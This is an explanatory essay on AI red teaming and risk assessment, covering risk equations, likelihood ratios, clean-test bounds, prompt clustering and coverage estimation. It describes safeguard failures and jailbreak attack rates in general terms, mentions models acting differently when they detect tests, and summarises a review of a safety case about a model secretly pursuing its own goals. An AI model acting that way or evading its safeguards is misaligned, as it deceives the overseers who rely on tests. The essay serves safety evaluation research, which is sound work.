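# What red teaming can establish about an AI model, and what a full risk assessment adds

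## Red teaming and risk assessment: the question each one answers

Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or by other models, for inputs or situations in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails. A full (or holistic) risk assessment is an estimate of how likely and severe the harm from a system would be where it is used, with a judgement on whether that risk is acceptable. Companies that build large AI models red-team them before release and then make public statements about the models' safety, so readers can easily mistake a red-teaming result for a measurement of risk.

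Suppose a tester, after some days of trying, gets a chatbot to write instructions for making a dangerous substance. If a colleague can repeat the exchange and get the same answer, the tester has an existence proof, which is a reproduced case showing that a failure or capability is possible, but not how common it is. The finding holds even if the chatbot refused a thousand other times. But it leaves most of a decision-maker's questions unanswered. The tester does not know how often people ask for this or who they are, and a curious student and a well-funded group would do very different things with the same text. The released product may have a filter that would have blocked the answer. The answer may be wrong, or may add nothing to what a library offers. Even a correct and useful answer leads to harm only if somebody gets the materials, does the work and escapes notice. A clean test, meaning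 a test or campaign that found no failure, leaves the same questions open, and its value depends heavily on how hard the testers looked.

### A search that adapts to the system

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the forms of red teaming that OpenAI has used. In manual red teaming, people write the prompts and judge the outputs. In automated red teaming, a model or a template produces the prompts, and sometimes a classifier (a program that sorts outputs into acceptable and unacceptable) grades the results. Teams also combine the two by having people write a first set of attacks and a model generate more like them. The testers may be employees or outsiders.

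When a red-teaming campaign produces a number, it is often an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that a human or automatic judge counts as successful. A harm rate is the share of trials of a specified kind in which the system produces a harmful result, and those trials may be ordinary conversations with no attacker. A system can have a high attack success rate and a very low harm rate in daily use.

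Red teaming comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it from the Prussian army's tabletop exercises of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, through Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation to the US National Security Agency, which in the 1980s had teams play the attacker against classified computer systems. In 2022, OpenAI brought in outside testers for its image generator DALL-E 2, and research groups at DeepMind and Anthropic published studies of red teaming on language models. A year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

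A benchmark is a standardised test that gives every model the same tasks, so anyone can compare scores between models or from one year to the next. Red-team results are much less comparable because the testers choose each prompt based on how the system responded to the last one. Two teams with different skills or budgets may well reach different findings about the same model.

Red teaming also overlaps with elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated tries or further training to get a model to do the most it can. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing with people from government, universities and companies, and reported that testers often use the two terms interchangeably (CSET, 2025). This confusion is a problem because attacking a guardrail tests whether the system will do what its developer has forbidden, while eliciting a capability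 tests whether the model can do it at all. Either kind of tester may get less out of the model than a more determined or better equipped user would, and that difference is called the elicitation gap.

### The chain from an attempt to a harm

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, summed over the scenarios that could lead to it. The likelihood has to refer to a stated event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) illustrates this with two events, "this interaction causes harm" and "some interaction causes harm this year". The same system can look safe when judged by the first and dangerous when judged by the second. If one conversation in fifty million led to an injury, a single user could reasonably ignore the chance, but a service with a billion conversations a year would cause about twenty injuries a year on average.

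Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as a product of three terms: how often something sets off a sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the size of the harm. For deliberate misuse they split the frequency into the number of actors and the number of attempts each one makes, because a capable model may attract new attackers and may also let existing ones work faster. If the model's help and the safeguards each get a link of their own, the chain for misuse becomes:

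R = Σₛ Nₛ × mₛ × fₛ × qₛ × Dₛ

R is the expected harm per year, and s runs over the scenarios. N is the number of attempts per year, m is the chance that the model can supply help that matters, f is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it, q is the chance that the attempt then succeeds, and D is the harm if it does. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model's capability from turning into harm, such as refusal training, filters, access limits or monitoring. For accidents, N is instead the number of ordinary uses, and q is the chance that a user acts on a bad answer and comes to harm.

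Each probability is conditional on the links before it. The people who get past a filter are probably also better than average at the rest of the job, so an analyst who estimates each link for the average user and multiplies the averages would understate the risk.

Some attempts would succeed even without AI. If q₀ is the chance of success without the model's help, the harm that the model adds in a scenario is N × m × f × (q − q₀) × D, provided that its release changes neither N nor D. The difference q − q₀ is one way to express uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other resources. A model that gives correct but easily available instructions may have a high m and f and still add almost no harm.

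Red teaming bears on some of these links much more than on others.

| Link | What a red team can contribute | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| N, attempts | Almost nothing | Usage records, incident data, knowledge of threat groups |
| m, the model helps | Proof that the model can produce the answer, and an expert's view of its quality | Systematic capability tests |
| f, safeguards fail | Proof that a way past them exists, the effort it took, a success rate for the attacks in the test | Evidence on the skill and persistence of real attackers |
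| q, the attempt succeeds | Little, unless the exercise includes the target | Uplift trials with people, past cases, expert estimates |
| D, the harm | Almost nothing | Damage records and models of consequences |

The version of the system that testers get determines which of the two middle links a campaign informs. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI may give testers an early model without safeguards to learn about its underlying capabilities, and a later one with refusals and filters to see what still gets through. The early model is often less helpful than the finished one, so testing it may not reveal all of m. It also has none of the protections that determine f after release.

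A red-teaming campaign cannot establish, for example, how much a language model helps a cyberattacker. According to CSET, that depends on the attacker's existing expertise, how the attacker uses the model, and the network under attack. Testing the model alone may imitate the attacker to some extent, but it leaves out the network.

A single red-team finding can still matter for the size of the risk. If a developer had assumed that safeguards fail one time in ten thousand, and a tester gets through them repeatedly in an afternoon, the estimate of f may have to rise by orders of magnitude, and R rises with it, even though nobody has learnt anything about N or D. The finding matters this much because the developer already had an estimate of f to correct. Without one, the tester can report only that f is greater than zero.

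Shorter chains are also used. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a survey of such methods, includes one with three factors: the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that harm follows. This chain is easier to fill in, but it has no separate factor for safeguards, where most red-teaming results belong.

### What a full assessment contains

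The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides risk management into identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the whole process. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, gives a more detailed list of steps. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to providers of the most advanced models.

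A risk assessment begins with threat models, which describe who or what could cause harm, by which steps and with which resources. Under the Code, developers write scenarios for each large-scale risk they identify. They also collect information that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts. They then test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The Code lists red teaming as one example of a testing method, along with question sets, benchmarks, simulations and human uplift studies. Developers also have to consider the software around the model, the computing power available to it when it runs, and how people are likely to use it.

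The developer then estimates probability and severity. Test results should change this estimate according to their likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if the system is unsafe than if it is acceptable. The Code leaves the format open, so the estimate could be a probability distribution over damage in euros or a single word such as "moderate". A reader who hears that a developer has "estimated the risk" should ask which format it used.

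Even with a risk estimate, a developer needs an acceptance rule to decide whether to release a model. Civil aviation uses a numerical rule. According to Murray and colleagues, the US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds limit the source of the risk (m in the symbols above) and not the risk itself.

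The Code permits such tiers, but developers who sign it must justify how their criteria keep the risk acceptable. They must also add a safety margin in case testers did not bring out all of the model's capabilities, those capabilities improve after the assessment, or someone gets round the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer restricts or withholds the model, adds protections and repeats the analysis. After release, the developer continues to monitor the model through user reports, rewards for people who find flaws, incident records and access for outside evaluators. A developer may also present the whole argument as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

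Practical constraints, as well as logical ones, limit how much red teaming can contribute to a risk assessment. Murray and colleagues list red teaming as a possible indicator for their risk models and consider it, along with uplift studies, the most comprehensive kind. But they based their own risk models on benchmarks, because red teaming takes a lot of resources and its results apply to one AI model and soon go out of date.

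### What practitioners concede

Ahmad and colleagues write in OpenAI's account of red teaming that the method alone is "not a panacea for risk assessment", partly because a finding describes one version of a system at one time, while developers keep changing the product. The work is also expensive. Testers need more knowledge to judge whether an output is dangerous as models become more capable, and more effort to produce a failure as models become more robust. They also want thresholds set by someone outside the company and accountability for the risks that testers discover, which are parts of a full assessment that more testing would not supply.

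Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) are harsher in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They reviewed 104 research papers and six exercises: five on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the public event at DEF CON. They found no agreement on the scope or structure of red teaming, or on the criteria for judging it. Who was on the team affected what it found. Crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to stick to failures that were quick to produce and leave harder ones untested, while two other exercises lasted six or seven months. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour.

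All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The releases may have been justified if the developers had fixed the failures or had good reason to think the remaining risk was small. But Feffer and colleagues often could not tell from public documents whether a developer had dealt with a problem, and they warn that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater". Their sample is small and comes from what companies chose to disclose, so it is weak evidence about companies' internal practices.

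Part of the trouble lies in how teams set up their searches. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of practitioners, found that they often neglect context when designing attacks and judging results. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a comparison with computer security, criticises AI red teams for often skipping practical threat modelling, which security teams treat as central. A team without a threat model can still produce an existence proof, but it will have trouble saying whose attempts the finding applies to, and so which N to multiply it by.

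Most teams also cannot say how much they have searched. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red teaming, says that current practice mainly aims for a comprehensive view of a model's "harm surface", and acknowledges that the field has no coherent theoretical foundation. This aim is usually called coverage, which means how much of the range of possible failures a test has searched, weighted by how much each failure matters.

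However, benchmarks cannot replace red teaming, because their designers have to decide in advance what to ask. Bengio and colleagues consider freedom from this constraint the key advantage of red teams. A red team can build inputs for a particular system and look for its worst behaviour, ways to misuse it and unexpected failures. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once many models score near the top, the test no longer separates them, and models increasingly distinguish some test tasks from real use and behave differently on them. Bengio and colleagues also warn that when a red team identifies no risks, this does not mean the risks are low.

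Feffer and colleagues' review supports using red teaming to discover problems. In each of the six exercises, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Similarly, red teamers testing OpenAI's GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, noticed that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, though no one intended it to. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI used the testers' data to develop protections and an evaluation that detects departures from the preset voices. OpenAI could then measure how often the failure occurred, at least in the conversations it had chosen for the test.

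## Statistical theory: what one failure and one clean test prove

One reproduced failure refutes a developer's claim that a model cannot do something, but no number of clean tests can prove the claim. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a section of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, explains that an evaluation can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A negative result means either that the model cannot do the task or that the testers have not found how to get the model to do it. GPT-4 seemed unable to play the video game Minecraft until researchers built suitable software around it.

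Likelihood ratios quantify the asymmetry. Let ε be a procedure's false-positive rate, the chance that it reports a failure from a model that cannot produce one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a reproduced failure a likelihood ratio of 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, the procedure is 100 times as likely to report a failure from a model that can produce one as from a model that cannot. This assumes that the procedure always finds the failure when the model can produce it. If it finds the failure half the time, the ratio is 50. A clean test has a ratio close to 1 when the failure is rare, because the testers would probably have seen nothing whether or not the model could produce it.

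How much a reported failure proves therefore depends on ε, which can be large when a program judges the outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with more than 6,000 human labels on outputs from attacked models and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. These errors accounted for much of the apparent success of some attacks, since a method that tries one request up to 10,000 times gives the judge as many chances to be wrong. Repeating the exchange helps little if the same judge marks the repeat, so a person who knows the subject has to read the output. Even the human labellers in this study scored whether the model had complied, not whether its instructions would work. A failure by that standard proves that a safeguard failed, but not that the model can supply useful help.

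Even a very small ε can be too large if the reported failure was improbable to begin with. In an experimental screening programme for newborns, one baby tested positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects 1 child in 250,000. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, calculate that the baby certainly has the disorder if the test never gives a false positive, but that the probability is only 4.9% if the false-positive rate is 1 in 13,000. At that rate, the positive result has a likelihood ratio of 13,000, which raises the odds from 1 to 250,000 to about 1 to 19. The six exercises in Feffer and colleagues' review suggest that red teams usually start from much higher prior odds.

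### The bound from a clean test

A clean test can make high failure rates implausible. Let p be the probability that a prompt leads to a harmful output, and suppose that testers draw n prompts independently. The chance that none of them produces harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

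The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the prompts were independent and a model gave no harmful answers, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers would be 0.57%, or 1 in 174. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

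Hanley and Lippman-Hand use the example of a contrast agent, a substance radiologists use in imaging. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in its first 167. The upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate is 1.8%, twelve times the known rate of the old one, so the new agent could still be worse despite its clean record.

Medicine routinely uses this calculation. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the bound when a side effect of interest never appeared in a drug's trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) presented the calculation as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well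 as how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three uses only the number of patients, so a careless search of 520 prompts gets the same bound as a careful one.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the "95%" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean test would have had at most a 5% chance of happening. It is easy to misread this as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. To state that probability, an analyst needs a prior, which is a view of how probable each rate was before the test.

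Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much a prior can matter. They return to the contrast agent and suppose that doctors expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and were 95% sure it was no more than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, this prior gives an estimated risk of 0.022% for the next patient and a 95% upper limit of 0.11% instead of 1.8%.

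Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations. In the newborn's case, using 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate makes the positive result look less serious. Their best estimate of that rate gives the baby a 5.3% chance of having the disorder, about three times the chance calculated from the bound. Someone who used such a bound for an automatic judge's false-positive rate would likewise be too quick to dismiss a reported failure.

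Developers often patch a model after a failure and then test it again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result that keeping the earlier record, failure included, and assuming the patch changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count from zero. Suppose the first prompt fails, the developer patches the model, and the next 520 prompts are clean. Restarting the count gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57%, while keeping the failure gives about 0.9%.

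### How far a clean test should change a belief

Kaur's paper, from APIsec Research Labs, asks how much a result should change an opinion about a model. It compares two hypotheses. Either the model is unsafe and produces harm at rate p, or it is acceptable and produces harm at a lower rate, rp. Kaur mostly sets r at one half, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean test is then:

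Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by Λ₀ gives the odds after a clean test. With 520 prompts and p at 1 in 1,000, Λ₀ is 0.77, so a clean test lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 44%. With p at 1 in 100, Λ₀ is about 0.07, and the probability falls from 50% to 7%. A clean test proves less about rarer harms because even an unsafe model would probably pass.

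To lower the likelihood ratio to a chosen value τ, testers need at least ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] clean prompts, or roughly −ln τ / (p(1 − r)). A harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many prompts. The table below gives Kaur's results for r = 0.5. The last column uses only the unsafe rate and gives the number of prompts at which an unsafe model would pass less than 5% of the time.

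| Harm rate if unsafe | Clean prompts to halve the odds of "unsafe" | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold | For an unsafe model to pass less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

Kaur compared eight public test suites with these requirements. The largest had 2,100 prompts, which is more than enough for a harm rate of 1 in 100. But an unsafe model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass AdvBench 59% of the time and the largest suite 12% of the time. Comparing two models is harder than bounding the harm rate of one. Testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has half the harm rate of an old one whose rate is 1 in 100.

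Kaur then assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. Under that limit, if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test with no failures cannot halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below that rate, because the rates for such dangers are disputed and largely unmeasured. For any that do, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building bigger benchmarks.

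This boundary depends on the budget and the standard of evidence. If the test has to cut the odds tenfold, 100,000 prompts are enough only for harm rates above about 4.6 in 100,000. A budget of ten million prompts would lower either figure a hundredfold, and automated testing may well make that many affordable. But the prompts would have to be genuinely different from each other, and the judge would have to raise almost no false alarms in ten million outputs. Kaur suggests using a more sensitive scoring rule to test for rarer harms, since borderline answers are more common than dangerous ones. A clean test would then be evidence about borderline answers, and someone would have to show that a model that avoids those also avoids dangerous ones.

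Self-driving cars present the same difficulty. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by RAND researchers that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, a death rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million miles. Zhao and colleagues reduce the testing required by using evidence gathered before the road tests. Their method asks an assessor for a partial belief, then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits it.

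Suppose an assessor can defend being 80% sure, before testing, that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, about 1,730 clean trials would then justify 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The classical calculation, which uses no prior and defines confidence differently, requires 2,995. The assessor still needs a good reason for the 80%. For conventional software, checking the design can provide one, but Zhao and colleagues say that most of the established ways of doing so can't be used with machine learning.

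### How much evidence a release needs

Kaur derives the required strength of evidence, τ, from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one for no reason, and let O₀ be the odds before the test that the model is unsafe. Release has the lower expected cost once those odds have fallen to 1/L, so the test has to supply:

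τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts if the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

The prior odds matter as much as the losses from a wrong decision. With the same losses and a harm rate of 1 in 100, a developer who starts at ten to one that the model is acceptable needs only 458 clean prompts, while a critic who starts at ten to one that it is unsafe needs 1,372. After 520 clean prompts, the developer would release the model and the critic would object, and both would be applying the rule correctly. More testing could bring them to agree, but at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 the critic would need nearly 140,000 prompts.

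### When a clean test outweighs an observed harm

Kaur also concludes that above a certain harm rate, a clean test is stronger evidence than a single observed harm. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, the clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The arithmetic is correct, but both results are evidence of safety. In 520 prompts, the unsafe model should produce about 5.2 harmful outputs and the acceptable one about 2.6. Exactly one harmful output is fewer than expected from either model, so it fits the acceptable model better.

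The next table converts Kaur's figures for 520 prompts into likelihood ratios and shows which hypothesis each result favours.

| Harm rate if unsafe | Harms expected if unsafe | Harms expected if acceptable | A clean test favours | One harm favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 2.6 | acceptable, 13.7 to 1 | acceptable, 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 1.3 | acceptable, 3.7 to 1 | acceptable, 1.8 to 1 |
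| 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.26 | acceptable, 1.3 to 1 | unsafe, 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.052 | 0.026 | acceptable, 1.03 to 1 | unsafe, 1.9 to 1 |

Whatever the unsafe rate, seeing one harm instead of none roughly doubles the odds of "unsafe" against "acceptable". One harm is evidence for "unsafe" only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%, and a clean test is the stronger evidence only when that rate is above about 0.13%. Between those figures, the two results point in opposite directions and the clean test is stronger, but both are weak evidence. At 0.2%, a clean test favours "acceptable" by 1.7 to 1 and one harm favours "unsafe" by 1.2 to 1.

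"Acceptable" in this comparison means only that the harm rate is half that of the "unsafe" model. A model that gave harmful answers to 1 request in 200 would count as acceptable next to one that did so for 1 in 100, even if the answers were instructions for a nerve agent. With r at one half, a single harm can never favour "unsafe" by more than 2 to 1. Suppose instead that a developer claims a harm rate of one in a million and a critic suspects one in a thousand. A single harm in 520 prompts then favours the critic's figure by almost 600 to 1, while a clean test favours the developer's by only 1.7 to 1. If the developer claims that the failure cannot happen at all, only the false-positive rate limits how strongly one failure counts against that claim.

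### Attacks that separate safe models from unsafe ones

Kaur extends the formula to any testing procedure, because red teamers do not have to work from a fixed list of prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure gets a harmful result from an unsafe model, and q₀ the same chance for an acceptable model. If none of n independent runs gets a harmful result, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

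The gap between q₁ and q₀ determines how well the procedure distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so its failure to break a model gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "acceptable". If the unsafe harm rate were 1 in 1,000, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match those odds. Three independent failures of the same campaign would give odds of 729 to 1.

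If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a model is no evidence that the model is acceptable, because failure was equally unlikely either way. If it breaks 85% of the acceptable ones, five failed runs together favor the model being acceptable by 7.6 to 1, which is weaker evidence than one failed run of the discriminating campaign. An attack success rate alone, which also has other validity problems, doesn't show whether a campaign discriminates between unsafe and acceptable models. When the undiscriminating campaign succeeds, it still proves that the tested model can be broken, but it does little to help anyone decide whether that model is worse than an acceptable one.

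To estimate q₁, testers must run the procedure on a positive control, a model they know has the dangerous capability, and count how often the capability appears. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the count. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. If the model under test behaves differently when it detects a test, the measured q₁ will be too high.

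An adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. An expert who sends a hundred messages chooses each one based on the previous replies, and if the expert is wrong about where the weakness lies, all hundred may miss for the same reason. A second trial requires starting again with another operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

If the hundred messages were independent trials, a clean result would put the failure rate below about 3%. If they count as a single trial, the same result only puts the success rate of such campaigns below 95%, which is almost no information. Getting that bound under 5% would take 59 clean campaigns. A few expert campaigns can still be strong evidence, as the 9 to 1 example shows, but only if somebody has measured how the same procedure performs on models whose condition is already known.

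### Similar prompts and the effective sample

Prompts on a fixed list may also not be independent. Benchmarks often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts to a group and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Substituting the effective sample size for the number of prompts raises the upper bound after a clean test from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that represents the grouping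 directly.

AdvBench has much of this repetition. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that more than 45% of its prompts were near-identical to another prompt in the set, and that only about 11% were unique by a looser standard of similarity. The paper argues that each group of duplicates tests a single malicious intent. The worked example assumed 520 independent prompts, so it overstates how much a clean test on AdvBench can establish.

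Duplication is a smaller problem in some other sets. *FUSE* (2026), a suite for testing dangerous capabilities, reports that 162 of its 200 harmful queries are effectively unique. An interval that treats all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of 1.11. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares ordinary standard errors with ones that account for groups of related questions. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected error was 3.05 times as large. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. The factor was 1.88 on a mathematics test that repeats each question in many languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test.

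*Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of whether chatbots refer people to professional help, takes the most cautious approach. It rephrased each item from two questionnaires five times, averaged the results within each of 42 symptom groups, and used 42 as the sample size. This assumes that all the prompts about one symptom give the same information, which probably overstates the uncertainty.

Ordinary error bars are useless for a clean test because the usual formula multiplies the observed failure rate by the observed success rate, which gives an error of zero when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using such error bars for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. In the paper's simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

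Grouping makes a clean test look like stronger evidence than it is, because it raises the chance that a faulty system will pass every item. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) similarly find that assuming independent tests can make reliability claims for a nuclear plant's protection system extremely optimistic. They show how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation and still get a usable bound.

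It can also be unclear whether a failure rate should count prompts or responses. Anthropic reported in its Claude 2 model card that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were bad. That number would be closer to what users experience, because they receive individual responses.

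### Assumptions behind the numbers

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and does not claim it is new. The harm rates are assumptions because developers have published few estimates for leading models. Kaur expects other plausible assumptions to change the exact percentages but not the general pattern, in which benchmarks are adequate at 1 in 100 and inadequate at 1 in 10,000. The eight suites also measure different things, and one tests whether models refuse too much. For adaptive red teaming, the results depend on q₁ and q₀, which are both hard to estimate.

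The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the queries, which is a reason not to read a benchmark result as a harm rate in ordinary use. The benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. The bound does not cover types of failure that nobody thought to test, and forecasting those takes other methods.

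*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. For each piece of evidence, the reviewers asked whether it would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They found this comparison, known as a likelihood ratio, useful for thinking about the evidence, but declined to give numbers because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the pieces of evidence too interdependent. They judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment. More data of the same kind would not have resolved their main doubts, which were about whether the tasks measured the right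 abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use.

Some researchers think that clean tests matter less than this suggests. If a model is dangerous, they argue, capable red teams will probably find an alarming demonstration, and a demonstration is enough to prompt a response. In Kaur's terms, they are assuming that q₁ is high. That assumption may be sound for dangers that skilled testers already know how to look for, but it is hard to check without positive controls.

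Evaluators have replied that people will treat a clean result as reassurance whatever caveats come with it, especially when a release depends on passing. This seems right, so a disclaimer about absence of evidence is not enough. A developer can at least publish the number of independent trials, the number of failures and the resulting bound, so readers see "below 1 in 174, for prompts like these" instead of "no harmful outputs". Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials.

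## Coverage: estimating the failures that testing has not found

Testers who report good coverage may mean that they tried every category of harm on a list, that they sampled widely from what people could type, or that the failures they have not found are few or unlikely. Only the third claim is relevant to risk, and the first two do not imply it.

Testers can cover every category on a list while testing very little within each one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 309 harmful requests from a public benchmark, had a model write 25 rewordings of each, and estimated how likely several small open models were to comply. The rewordings kept the meaning and were not designed as attacks, but they could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. For a request about how to make someone feel inferior because of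 their gender, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about 5 in a trillion with the original wording and about 1.5 in a thousand with one of the rewordings. A tester who tried only the original wording would mark the category as covered without finding the failure.

A model's answers to an identically worded request vary because it chooses its words partly at random. When Angell and colleagues took only the most likely answer to each of 313 requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

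Wide sampling has limits too. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write half a million different questions for a DeepMind chatbot, which gave offensive replies to 3.7% of them. They then trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word, so it was mostly exploiting a single weakness. The original half a million questions were far more varied, but each was only the opening of a conversation, so they could not reveal failures that take several turns to develop. Perez and colleagues therefore treat finding no failures as evidence of low risk only for the kind of inputs tested.

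### Counting the failures seen once

Testers who want to estimate how many failures they have not found face the same problem as ecologists who survey insects in a rainforest and want to know how much their sample has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the ecologists' statistics to fuzzing, a method of software testing in which one program feeds another huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and each kind of program behaviour to a species.

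The estimate uses the types that turned up exactly once. If a sample contains many one-off failures, it has probably missed many others, whereas if every type has turned up repeatedly, there is probably little left to find. Let n be the number of tests, including those without a failure, and let k₁ be the number of failure types seen exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is then:

chance that the next test reveals a new failure type ≈ k₁ / n

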